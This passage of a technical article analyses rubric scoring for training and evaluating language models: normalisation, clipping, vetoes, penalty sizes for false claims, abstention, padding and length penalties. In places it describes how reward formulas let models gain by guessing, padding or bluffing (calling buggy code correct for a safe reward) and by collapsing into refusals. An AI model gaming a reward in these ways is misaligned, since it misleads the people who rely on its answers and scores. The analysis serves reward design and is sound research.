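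Averages across prompts can also change enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two models answer the van question and a second question whose rubric has 14 possible points and no penalties.

| | Raw sum, van | Raw sum, second question | Average positive-total | Average min-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 9 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Model Y | 5 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Model X leads by 4 points on the van question. The positive-total score divides this lead by 14. The min-normalised score divides it by 21, which makes it too small to offset Model Y's 3 points on the second question. Published scores that use different formulas are therefore not comparable, even if the benchmarks have similar rubrics.

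Adding another reward to the rubric score causes a similar problem. If a developer adds a bonus of 0.12 for following a requested format, and only Answer A earns it, Answer B still wins on the positive-total score by 0.64 to 0.62, but Answer A wins on the min-normalised score by 0.79 to 0.76. A developer who changes the formula should therefore adjust the bonus too.

### Clipping

Positive-total scores can be negative, so some benchmarks replace negative results with zero. Akyürek and colleagues do this only to a model's average over all prompts. A benchmark could instead set each response's negative score to zero before averaging, which has a much larger effect.

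Suppose one model scores 0.5 on each of two prompts, and another scores 1.0 on the first and −0.5 on the second. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.25, and clipping the averages at 0 changes neither. Clipping each response's score instead raises the −0.5 to 0, so both models average 0.5 and the second model's harmful answer is scored the same as an empty one.

*MOREBENCH* criticises HealthBench's formula, which also divides by the positive total, on the grounds that clipping hides whether a response with no merits has faults. This is true if each response's score is clipped, since the empty answer and the faults-only answer would both score 0. But the formula as printed in *MOREBENCH* clips the average, so the faults-only answer still contributes −0.5, and the information is lost only if the model's whole average is negative.

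Clipping each response would do more damage in training. Suppose a policy writes an empty answer, one that only states the invented tax rule, and a faults-only answer. The raw sums are 0, −4 and −7, but the clipped scores are all 0, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose scores are all equal. A response that is already below zero can also contain further faults without lowering its score. This is most likely on hard prompts, where responses earn few points. The min-normalised score needs no clipping and gives the three answers different scores of 0.33, 0.14 and 0. Clipping only a benchmark average can't affect training, because it happens after all the grading.

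### Half credit on a penalty

Sharma and colleagues give half credit for partially satisfied criteria, which works in the same formulas. For example, an answer that says a first van "may" be free of tax for a year might lose 2 points instead of 4.

Sharma and colleagues also report stricter scores, counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This is stricter only for rewards. If an answer half-meets the criterion for a clear recommendation, worth 5 points, and half-commits the tax fault, worth −4, it loses the partial credit but also avoids the partial penalty.

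| Treatment of partial verdicts | Recommendation | Tax rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit | +2.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Partial counts as not satisfied | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict in both directions | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The conversion removes both the credit for the recommendation and the penalty for the half-invented rule. On ResearchRubrics, it lowered the scores of all three research agents by 6 to 8 percentage points, to 61.5% for Gemini's, 59.7% for OpenAI's and 48.7% for Perplexity's. Rewards make up most of each rubric, so the lost credit outweighed the removed penalties. The scores would have fallen further if partial faults had counted in full.

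Counting failures also requires care with signs. Sharma and colleagues define a failure as any criterion with the verdict "not satisfied". Taken literally, this includes every penalty that a report avoids. Chen and colleagues account for signs when they measure whether a revision makes a report worse. They multiply each criterion's weight by its verdict before and after the revision, and count damage if the product falls. If a revised version of Answer B gained a section on logos, the product for that criterion would fall from 0 to −2. By this measure, five research agents asked to change a report's content damaged, on average, 31% of the criteria they had previously handled well.

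### Letting one fault cancel the score

All these formulas let a response make up for a fault by earning points elsewhere. Without the logo section and the repetition, Answer A would have a raw sum of 10 and beat Answer B despite its invented tax rule. A veto prevents this by cancelling the credit of any response that has a particular fault.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, used a veto to train a model that answers questions about images. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote rubrics for 50,248 questions, with pitfalls for common misreadings and invented details. The pitfalls have avoidance wording, so a verdict of 1 always means that the response did well. The reward works as follows:

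1. A judge compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives it 1 or 0.
2. The judge checks the response against the rubric. The rubric score is E / P and leaves the pitfalls out.
3. The reward is a weighted average of these two scores, plus a separate reward for correct formatting.
4. If the judge confirms that the response fell into a pitfall, it loses both the answer credit and the rubric credit.

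If the invented tax rule were the only pitfall in the van rubric and acted as a veto, Answer A would score 0 and Answer B would keep its 0.64. Gemini's instructions ask for weights of −1 or −2 on pitfalls, but a veto would reduce the score to 0 with either weight.

Under the veto, Answer A would score the same as an empty answer, even though it explains the real tax rules and compares the costs correctly. Once a response triggers the veto, nothing else in it affects the rubric reward. If every response in a group triggers it, the rubric provides no information for training.

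A veto also increases the harm from a wrong verdict. If the judge mistakenly decided that Answer B had invented a tax rule, subtraction would lower its positive-total score from 0.64 to 0.36, and a veto would lower it to 0. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger of their two training judges wrongly marked a criterion as met in about 5% of its verdicts. If a judge had a 5% chance of making that mistake on each of three veto criteria, independently, about 14% of faultless responses would lose all credit.

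A rubric that combines a veto with ordinary penalties must also set the vetoed score low enough that triggering the veto never raises an answer's score. An answer with only the logo section and padding would have a positive-total score of −0.21. If a veto set the score to 0, adding the invented tax rule would raise that answer's score. Tian and colleagues don't have this problem because no part of their reward goes below zero.

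They compared training on the rubrics with two alternatives. The table shows average scores on two groups of benchmarks.

| Training | General and academic knowledge | Visual mathematics, charts and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 64.93 | 58.45 |
| Then reinforcement learning on the final answer only | 66.25 | 61.94 |
| Then reinforcement learning on the final answer and the rubric | 68.04 | 62.45 |

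The rubrics helped on average, but on MathVerse, a test of visual mathematics, the score was 49.37 with rubrics and 52.16 without. Tian and colleagues didn't compare the veto with subtracting points, or train on the rubrics without the veto, so the gains could come entirely from the positive criteria.

The last row also uses a more complicated way of combining verdicts. It compares responses on each positive criterion separately, then adds the results using the weights, instead of comparing each response's total points. This gives more influence to criteria that few responses meet. If one response in a group of eight meets a criterion, its standardised score on that criterion is 2.65, compared with 1 if half the group meets it. The judge also identifies the sentence behind each verdict, and the credit applies only to the text up to the end of that sentence. With a single total per response,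 the average in the first column was 67.74, so these refinements added just 0.30 points.

### One mark from a judge who reads the whole rubric

A developer can also let the judge combine the criteria instead of using a formula. Gunjal and colleagues compared a single rating from 1 to 10, which they call implicit aggregation, with a weighted sum, which they call explicit aggregation. A judge who gives one rating sees all the criteria with their importance labels, and can treat an invented tax rule as fatal in an answer that relies on it and as minor in one that mentions it in passing, which a fixed weight doesn't allow.

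The model trained with implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with a model trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench calculates scores by adding signed weights, so the model trained on a single overall rating did better than the model trained on a weighted sum, even on a benchmark scored with a weighted sum.

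This doesn't prove that judges combine criteria better than formulas do. Gunjal and colleagues tested only one set of hand-picked weights for their instance-specific rubrics. The confused wording of the pitfalls may also have put the formula at a disadvantage. A judge that reads "Pitfall Criteria: Does not mention the risks" can work out from the label that the omission is bad, whereas a formula that gives this criterion a weight of +0.9 rewards the omission. They didn't test this explanation.

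A judge can misread the signs of the weights under implicit aggregation too. It is told to give a higher score to a response that satisfies all the rubrics. Answer A satisfies all seven criteria in the van rubric, including the three penalties, so a judge that took the instruction literally would prefer it to Answer B.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on rubrics with and without pitfalls, and both scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. They suggest that the generated pitfalls were not specific enough to help, because anticipating a model's mistakes often takes human expertise. Removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, to 38.8%, so telling the judge which criteria mattered most was apparently unnecessary.

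With rubrics that average 7.5 criteria, grading a group of 16 responses takes about 120 verdicts under explicit aggregation, which judges each criterion separately, but only 16 ratings under implicit aggregation, which gives each response a single rating. But a rating has only ten possible values, so some of the 16 responses must tie, and the training procedure can't distinguish between tied responses. Under explicit aggregation, the raw sum for the van rubric has 22 possible values, from −7 to 14.

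## How large the penalty for a false claim should be

Choosing the size of a penalty means deciding how confident a model should be before it makes a claim. If the van rubric deducts too little for a false statement about tax, a model that is unsure of the law scores best by guessing. If the rubric deducts too much, the model scores best by leaving tax out, even when it is probably right.

### The rule for short answers

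The calculation is easiest for questions with one right answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing facts partly because most tests give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

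p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) corrects it to 3. The later paper also describes an equivalent scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − t, 0 and −t for the same three outcomes. All three schemes have the same threshold. The gaps between outcomes are the same in the last two schemes but larger in the first, which can matter in training.

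Examiners have long used the same idea, known as negative marking. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests. The deductions can be small. The old SAT took away a quarter of a point for a wrong choice among five options, so a blind guess gained nothing on average (1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0), but a student who could rule out even one option was better off guessing. With that deduction, answering is worthwhile at any confidence above 20%, a threshold far too low for tax advice.

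Nine of the ten popular AI benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Some newer evaluations subtract points for wrong answers. The "net score" that Anthropic reported for a Claude model in 2026 adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge, uses the same scoring.

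The size of the penalty can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses a point, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

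Simply telling a model about the penalty has a limited effect. Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompts they gave to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the threshold rose, but when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, they all scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded even less. They typically declined less than 1% of questions, even when the penalty was 100 points.

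### Extending the rule to a rubric

These papers apply the threshold to whole answers. The derivation below uses the same reasoning to extend the threshold to single claims in a rubric. This extension is not a published result, and none of the training experiments discussed later tests it directly.

Suppose a claim earns g points if it is true and costs w points if it is false and the judge notices. The judge notices a false claim with probability d. If the model's confidence in the claim is c, making it changes the expected score by

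c × g − (1 − c) × d × w

and leaving it out changes nothing. The claim therefore pays when

c > d × w / (g + d × w)

In the van rubric, correct tax treatment earns 3 points and an invented tax rule loses 4. If the judge notices every invented rule, the threshold probability for stating a rule is 4/7, or 0.57. If the judge notices only half of them, the effect is the same as halving the penalty. The threshold falls to 2/5, or 0.40, so a model can gain on average by stating a tax rule that is more likely to be false than true.

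A firm about to sign a lease would probably want more than 57% confidence. Rearranging the formula gives the penalty needed for a chosen threshold t:

w = g × t / (d × (1 − t))

A 75% threshold on the 3-point tax claim requires a penalty of 9 points if the judge notices every false claim and 18 points if the judge notices half. A 90% threshold requires 27 and 54 points, respectively.

No severity scale in the benchmarks goes that high. The table shows the highest threshold possible on a scale from −5 to +5, like the one in ResearchRubrics.

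| Reward for the claim if true | All false claims noticed | Half noticed |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 83% | 71% |
| +3 | 63% | 45% |
| +5 | 50% | 33% |

A capped scale is therefore weakest for the most important claims. If a correct claim earns +5, even the heaviest penalty, −5, discourages only claims held with less than 50% confidence. Widening the scale to ±10 doesn't help if the rewards grow too. A rubric writer who wants a higher threshold for an important claim has to reduce its reward, allow penalties larger than any reward, or make false claims easier to notice.

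The formula depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- *The model knows how likely it is to be right.* *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that a scoring rule supplies an incentive but not this knowledge. Models may also make poor use of what they know. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B received explicit thresholds, and an extra percentage point of confidence made up for only about 0.66 points of threshold.
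- *An unnoticed false claim earns nothing.* A judge who believes an invented rule may also award the 3 points for correct tax treatment. If that happens every time the judge misses the fault, and the judge misses half, the threshold drops from 0.40 to 0.14.
- *Leaving the claim out costs nothing.* If the rubric also deducted 2 points for ignoring tax, the threshold with perfect detection would drop from 0.57 to 0.29.
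- *The claim could earn a reward.* If no positive criterion covers a claim, g is 0, and any penalty that the judge sometimes applies is enough to make the claim unprofitable. A tax holiday for first-time leasers is such a claim if the reward requires the real deductions. The size of the penalty matters mainly for guesses at something the rubric rewards.

### When one penalty covers many errors

A penalty criterion is either met or not met, so false claims after the first don't lower the score further. An answer with five invented tax rules loses the same 4 points as an answer with one.

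If a rubric applies only one penalty regardless of the number of false claims, a long series of guesses can raise the expected score even when each guess alone would not. Suppose a rubric lists ten facts worth 1 point each and has a single penalty of −4 for stating anything false. The model's guess at each fact has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the judge notices every error.

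| Facts stated | Expected score, one penalty for the whole answer | Expected score, 4 points off per false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| 5 | +0.2 | −2.5 |
| 10 | +3.1 | −5.0 |

Ten guesses at 70% confidence will contain at least one error 97% of the time. The model's expected loss is therefore almost the full 4 points, but its expected gain is 7. Penalising every false claim separately keeps the threshold at 80% however long the answer is. Kalai and colleagues recognise this problem in their own framework, which counts a biography with one falsehood and a biography with ten as the same error. They suggest that degrees of error would be more natural in such cases.

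Listing specific falsehoods as separate penalties solves this only for errors the rubric writer foresees. The general solution is to extract every factual claim from the answer and check each one.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this during training. Their checker, a faster version of a tool called VeriScore, uses a language model to split an answer into claims and compares each with the results of a web search. The original took about two minutes per answer, too slow for reinforcement learning, and running the steps in parallel brought this below five seconds. If an answer has T claims and the search supports F of them, its reward is

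F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers it to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

These three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and the settings λ and μ control the influence of the last two.

The precision term has no fixed confidence threshold. Adding a claim raises it, on average, only if the model's confidence exceeds the current value of F/(T + 1). If nine of an answer's ten claims are supported, the model needs more than 82% confidence to gain from adding another, compared with 36% if only four are. Here too, false claims reduce the penalty for later wrong guesses but don't eliminate it.

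Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and averaged the results over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
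| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Three of the trained versions roughly halved the number of unsupported claims, while the one with a high weight on detail cut it by only about a quarter. The precision-only model gave more supported facts than the original did, although Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone encourages short, vague answers. However, the model's answers got worse by drifting from the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were hard to find, then stated many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term fixed most of this drift but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

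*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also scores every claim, but combines precision with recall, the share of a list of expected facts that the answer covers. Adding general facts about immigration law to an answer about Leon Wildes would not raise its recall. A rubric's positive criteria also list what an answer should cover, so a developer could keep them and replace only the general penalty for false claims with a count of those claims. Neither experiment subtracts a fixed number of points per false claim, so the threshold in the table of guesses remains untested in training.

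### Training with penalties on short answers

Experiments on short answers vary the penalty more directly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1, and "I don't know" 0. They also tried scoring "I don't know" at 0.5 and at −0.5, and a binary version that treated it as a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with access to retrieved documents, along with the confidence threshold each scheme implies.

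| Score for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as wrong) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from the binary scheme to a threshold of 50% halves the wrong answers and lowers accuracy by 3.7 points. Raising the threshold to 75% lowers accuracy by another 6.1 points and reduces the error rate by only 3.6 points. Wei and colleagues call the neutral score (the 50% threshold) the best balance, but they judge this by correct answers minus wrong ones, which assumes a threshold of 50%. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points instead of 1, the +0.5 scheme (the 75% threshold) would score higher.

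The model declined selectively. On a set of questions that almost no method answered correctly, it declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong, whereas some models trained only for accuracy were wrong nearly every time.

Mohamadi and colleagues used the same three outcomes and tested penalties from 0 to 20. On hard competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without a penalty got 11.4% of answers wrong. A penalty of 1 cut this to 6.25% and left 87.6% correct, about one percentage point fewer than without a penalty. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and answered only about 63% of all problems correctly. As with TruthRL, most of the improvement that could be had without losing many correct answers came from having any penalty at all.

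On logic puzzles, where difficulty is easier to control, penalties of 1 to 5 reduced errors from about 15% to below 2%. The models declined to answer 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

A larger penalty doesn't always strengthen the training signal. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a step in GRPO that divides scores by their spread within a group. Suppose four responses are wrong and four decline to answer. After the division, the wrong ones score −1 and the others +1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects training only in groups with at least three different scores, and these were rare.

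He and colleagues wanted one model that would follow whatever threshold the user put in the prompt. With the division, the model declined equally often at every threshold. Without it, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of declined questions from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the remaining questions from about 68% to 81%. But very large penalties then dominated training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all the points at high thresholds while keeping the ratio of rewards to penalties the same.

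Rubric scores usually take many values, so the problem should be milder for them. But if a group of answers about the van differ only in whether they invent a tax rule, standard GRPO will treat penalties of 1 and 10 the same.

### Evasive answers

A model can avoid every penalty by declining to answer, and heavy penalties sometimes lead it to decline everything. With a penalty of 20, Mohamadi and colleagues' model declined every puzzle, even though many were worth attempting. At that penalty, answering improves the expected score when the model is more than 95% likely to be right, and the model trained with a penalty of 10 was right more than 99% of the time when it answered.

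*KARL* (2026) offers an explanation. Early in training, the groups from which a model learns when to decline mostly contain wrong answers and refusals but no correct answers. Each of these groups makes refusing more likely. If the model comes to refuse every time, all its scores are equal and it stops learning. The paper calls this an "abstention trap". It isn't always permanent. The model with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300.

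The penalty that makes a model decline every question differs between models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" on medical multiple-choice questions made IBM's Granite 2B decline every question. With the same reward, a Qwen 4B model declined 41%, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The reward did little on open-ended questions because the models rarely said "I don't know", so training had few such answers to reinforce.

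Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that such collapses can be anticipated by comparing the reward for the safe option with the average reward for a real attempt, measured before training. In one of their tasks, a model reads a program and either calls it correct, which always earns a small reward, or calls it buggy and gives an input meant to make it fail, which earns a larger reward if the program does fail. The model can therefore call a buggy program correct and still earn the small reward. In seven settings, including one where the safe option was "I don't know" on school mathematics, no run collapsed into the safe option if attempts initially earned more on average. Runs in which attempts initially earned much less than the safe option did collapse. This suggests that a penalty is risky if its threshold exceeds the model's average success rate, even when the model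 could answer some questions reliably.

They also found that rewarding attempts too much causes errors. When an average attempt earned three times the reward of the bluff, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy. It worked better to start with a large reward for attempts and reduce it once the model had improved. On a hard logic task, this kept the model honest on at least 67% of the problems where it could bluff, compared with 4–15% when training used the lower reward from the start. The equivalent for penalties would be to start with small ones and increase them as the model improves.

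*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for refusing separately for each question. It estimates how often the model answers the question correctly and gives a larger reward for refusing when that rate is low. It reduces this reward if the model refuses too often across a batch of questions.

A model can also learn to evade questions without penalties. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, which has no penalties and teaches a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it has failed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, while the TruthRL model declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

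Under a rubric, a response can evade a single topic. Answer B about the van doesn't mention tax, so it misses 3 points, but its scores for the recommendation and cost comparison don't change. If the rubric's writer discourages that omission by raising the reward for correct tax treatment to 5 points, the confidence needed to justify a guess drops from 57% to 44%.

A small reward for admitting uncertainty, by contrast, raises the threshold. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for making no claim about tax and telling the firm to check the rules with an accountant. Stating a tax rule is then worthwhile only if its expected score is above 1 point, so the threshold rises to (4 + 1)/(4 + 3), or 71%, with the same penalty. On a scale capped at 5, a reward of 2 would raise the threshold for a 5-point claim from 50% to 70%. TruthRL's results are a reason to keep the reward small, since giving half a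 point for "I don't know" removed more correct answers than wrong ones.

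## Penalising off-topic material and padding

An answer about the van can be entirely true and still waste the owner's time. Suppose a model has made its recommendation and compared the costs, then adds five vague sentences about lease conditions. Each has an independent 30% chance of convincing the judge that the answer mentions mileage limits, which earns 2 points. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so together they add 1.66 points on average. The van rubric deducts 1 point for padding, so the five sentences still raise the expected score even if the judge applies the penalty every time.

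### Why a fixed penalty seldom deters filler

The table compares the van rubric's single penalty with a smaller penalty for each sentence of filler. It assumes that the sentences succeed or fail independently and that the judge notices all of them.

| Filler sentences | Expected gain | Net, 1 point off once | Net, 0.25 off per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 1.02 | +0.02 | +0.52 |
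| 3 | 1.31 | +0.31 | +0.56 |
| 5 | 1.66 | +0.66 | +0.41 |
| 10 | 1.94 | +0.94 | −0.56 |

The single penalty deters a model from adding one speculative sentence but not two. More filler adds no further penalty, so a model that pads at all scores highest by padding heavily. If each speculative sentence is penalised, the model scores highest by adding three, and adding ten loses points.

A single 2-point penalty would also work here, because the filler can earn at most the 2 points for mileage limits. In a longer rubric, the same filler might meet several criteria, but the severity scales limit the penalty for a tangent to 1 point on ResearchRubrics and 3 on PRBench, regardless of how many points the rubric offers.

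### What length and score can show

On ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues found that length correlated with score at 0.24 to 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI agents, and less for Perplexity's. Even a correlation of 0.28 means length accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores.

Akyürek and colleagues compared the models' average answer length and score on PRBench, counting only letters and digits so that formatting didn't add to the length. In finance, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT OSS 120B, but its answers were much shorter.

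Neither result separates useful detail from filler. A long report may score well because it meets more of the rubric's criteria, or because a judge with more text to search finds more reasons to mark criteria as met. Kimi's answers may convey the same information as Claude's in fewer words, or they may contain less information and fewer mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues point out that separating these explanations would take an experiment that changes the length of a response while keeping its information constant. For the van, a researcher could grade three versions of Answer B:

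- the original, which gives a recommendation and a cost comparison
- a version twice as long that only restates the same points
- another version of that length that adds the correct tax treatment and the mileage limits

If the second version scored higher than the first, the judge would be rewarding length. If only the third version scored higher than the first, the judge would be rewarding information. The researcher would also need to ask people who lease vans which version they preferred, because a rubric can reward information they don't want.

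Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to this experiment in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their benchmark has 1,536 medical questions in Chinese, with criteria written by physicians. They asked two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, default and detailed answers to the same 406 cases. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,520. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.058 for each additional 1,000 characters.

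The same models answered the same questions at every length, so differences between models or questions can't explain the rise. But a model asked for detail adds facts as well as words, and Zhao and colleagues note that their figure combines the effects of both.

### Criteria aimed at filler

A specific criterion, such as one that penalises advice on designing a logo, does not lower the score for useful detail, but an answer could avoid the penalty by giving irrelevant advice on choosing a paint colour instead.

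A general criterion covers any tangent, so rubric writers don't have to predict each model's habits. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) add the same requirement to every checklist, that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information. The judge must then decide what is excessive.

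Judges can rate an answer's verbosity too high or too low. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reproduces a language model's review of its own verbosity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 2 means moderate length without padding. Four of the eight listed ratings matched the reference. The model had given a 4 to an answer that should have received a 2, then described it as "just a long but useful explanation". It had also given a short answer a 1, meaning brief and to the point, while the reference gave that answer a 2 because it contained a useful explanation. Eight examples can't establish an error rate, but they show how a judge applying a criterion against padding can penalise a good explanation.

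The weight of a general criterion should also depend on the size of the rubric. One point is 7% of the 14 points available in the van rubric, but only 2% of a rubric with 50. A developer could set the penalty at a fixed share of the positive total, or have the judge count unnecessary sentences and deduct points for each. With a deduction per sentence, every extra sentence of filler would lower the score, but a mistaken judge could deduct several points for one useful paragraph.

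### Separate rewards for relevance, accuracy and completeness

An early attempt to charge for irrelevant material piece by piece was Fine-Grained RLHF. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's judgements of a model's answers.) Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark the faulty parts of answers to factual questions. They used these marks to train three reward models:

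- The relevance model checks each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons, for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. It returns +1 if it finds none and −1 if it does.
- The factuality model checks each sentence against reference passages and also returns +1 or −1.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer one score for how much of the needed information it contains.

The training reward multiplies each result by a weight, normally 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Each irrelevant part therefore subtracts 0.3, however many came before it. For the relevance reward alone, adding another part raises the expected reward only if that part is more likely than not to pass.

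Wu and colleagues then changed only the relevance weight and trained the model again.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Parts that pass on relevance | Sentences that pass on factuality | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 74.9 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 98.7 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 109.6 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 shortened answers by 24%, and lowering it to 0.2 lengthened them by 11%. The shorter answers were more relevant but less complete and less accurate. Wu and colleagues think this is because the relevance reward made the model less likely to use the reference passages, which supplied background and correct facts. The scores in the last three columns come from the same reward models that guided the training, so they may overstate how well it worked. But Wu and colleagues also read 30 sets of answers themselves and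 found the same pattern in 24 of them.

Removing the relevance reward had a much larger effect. On a separate set of questions, average answer length rose from 101.8 to 179.3, and the model copied long stretches of the passages into its answers. Its completeness score nearly tripled, but its answers overlapped less with those written by people. A rubric with only positive criteria gives a model much the same incentive to pad its answers, although there are no passages to copy from.

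For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a model on people's overall preferences between answers. It made fewer factual errors than the starting model, but its answers contained more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. The version trained with three rewards had fewer of all these faults. However, its relevance improved only slightly, and the model they trained, T5-large, is tiny by current standards.

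### Subtracting points for length

A program can penalise length without a judge by counting characters. NVIDIA's negative weight on verbosity instead relies on a model to predict how people would rate an answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies a length penalty to HealthBench after the judge has finished scoring. Answers of 2,000 characters keep their score, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them:

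adjusted score = score − k × (length − 2,000) / 500

For HealthBench, k is 2.99 on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the eight models in the system card.

| Model | Average length in characters | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest score of the eight models before the adjustment and the lowest after it. GPT-5.6 Sol rises from seventh to joint second. On HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark for questions from clinicians, the adjustment doesn't change the models' order. The penalty on this benchmark is about half as large, and the models' scores are further apart. OpenAI now recommends the newer benchmark because it believes scores on the original are approaching a limit set by noise.

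Zhao and colleagues made a similar adjustment using the slope from their experiment with concise and detailed answers. The adjustment left the order of ten models unchanged on cases built from real laboratory reports. On simpler written cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. They present this only as a check on how far length affects the ranking, because they measured the slope on two models and applied it to all ten. The slope also includes credit for useful facts, so subtracting it removes some points that longer answers deserved.

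The right size for the length penalty varies widely between benchmarks. OpenAI deducts 0.20 points per 500 characters on one version of HealthBench and 3.92 on another. Zhao and colleagues' slope equals 2.9 points per 500 characters, almost the same as OpenAI's main figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because a Chinese character carries more information than an English letter.

### Dividing the score by length

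*MOREBENCH* corrects for length by multiplying the average score by 1,000 and dividing it by the average response length in characters, rather than by subtracting points. The paper argues that a model should be efficient as well as thorough because people facing real moral dilemmas have limited time. The table applies this formula and OpenAI's HealthBench penalty to the same scores.

| Score | Length | Divided by length, as in MoReBench | With OpenAI's HealthBench penalty |
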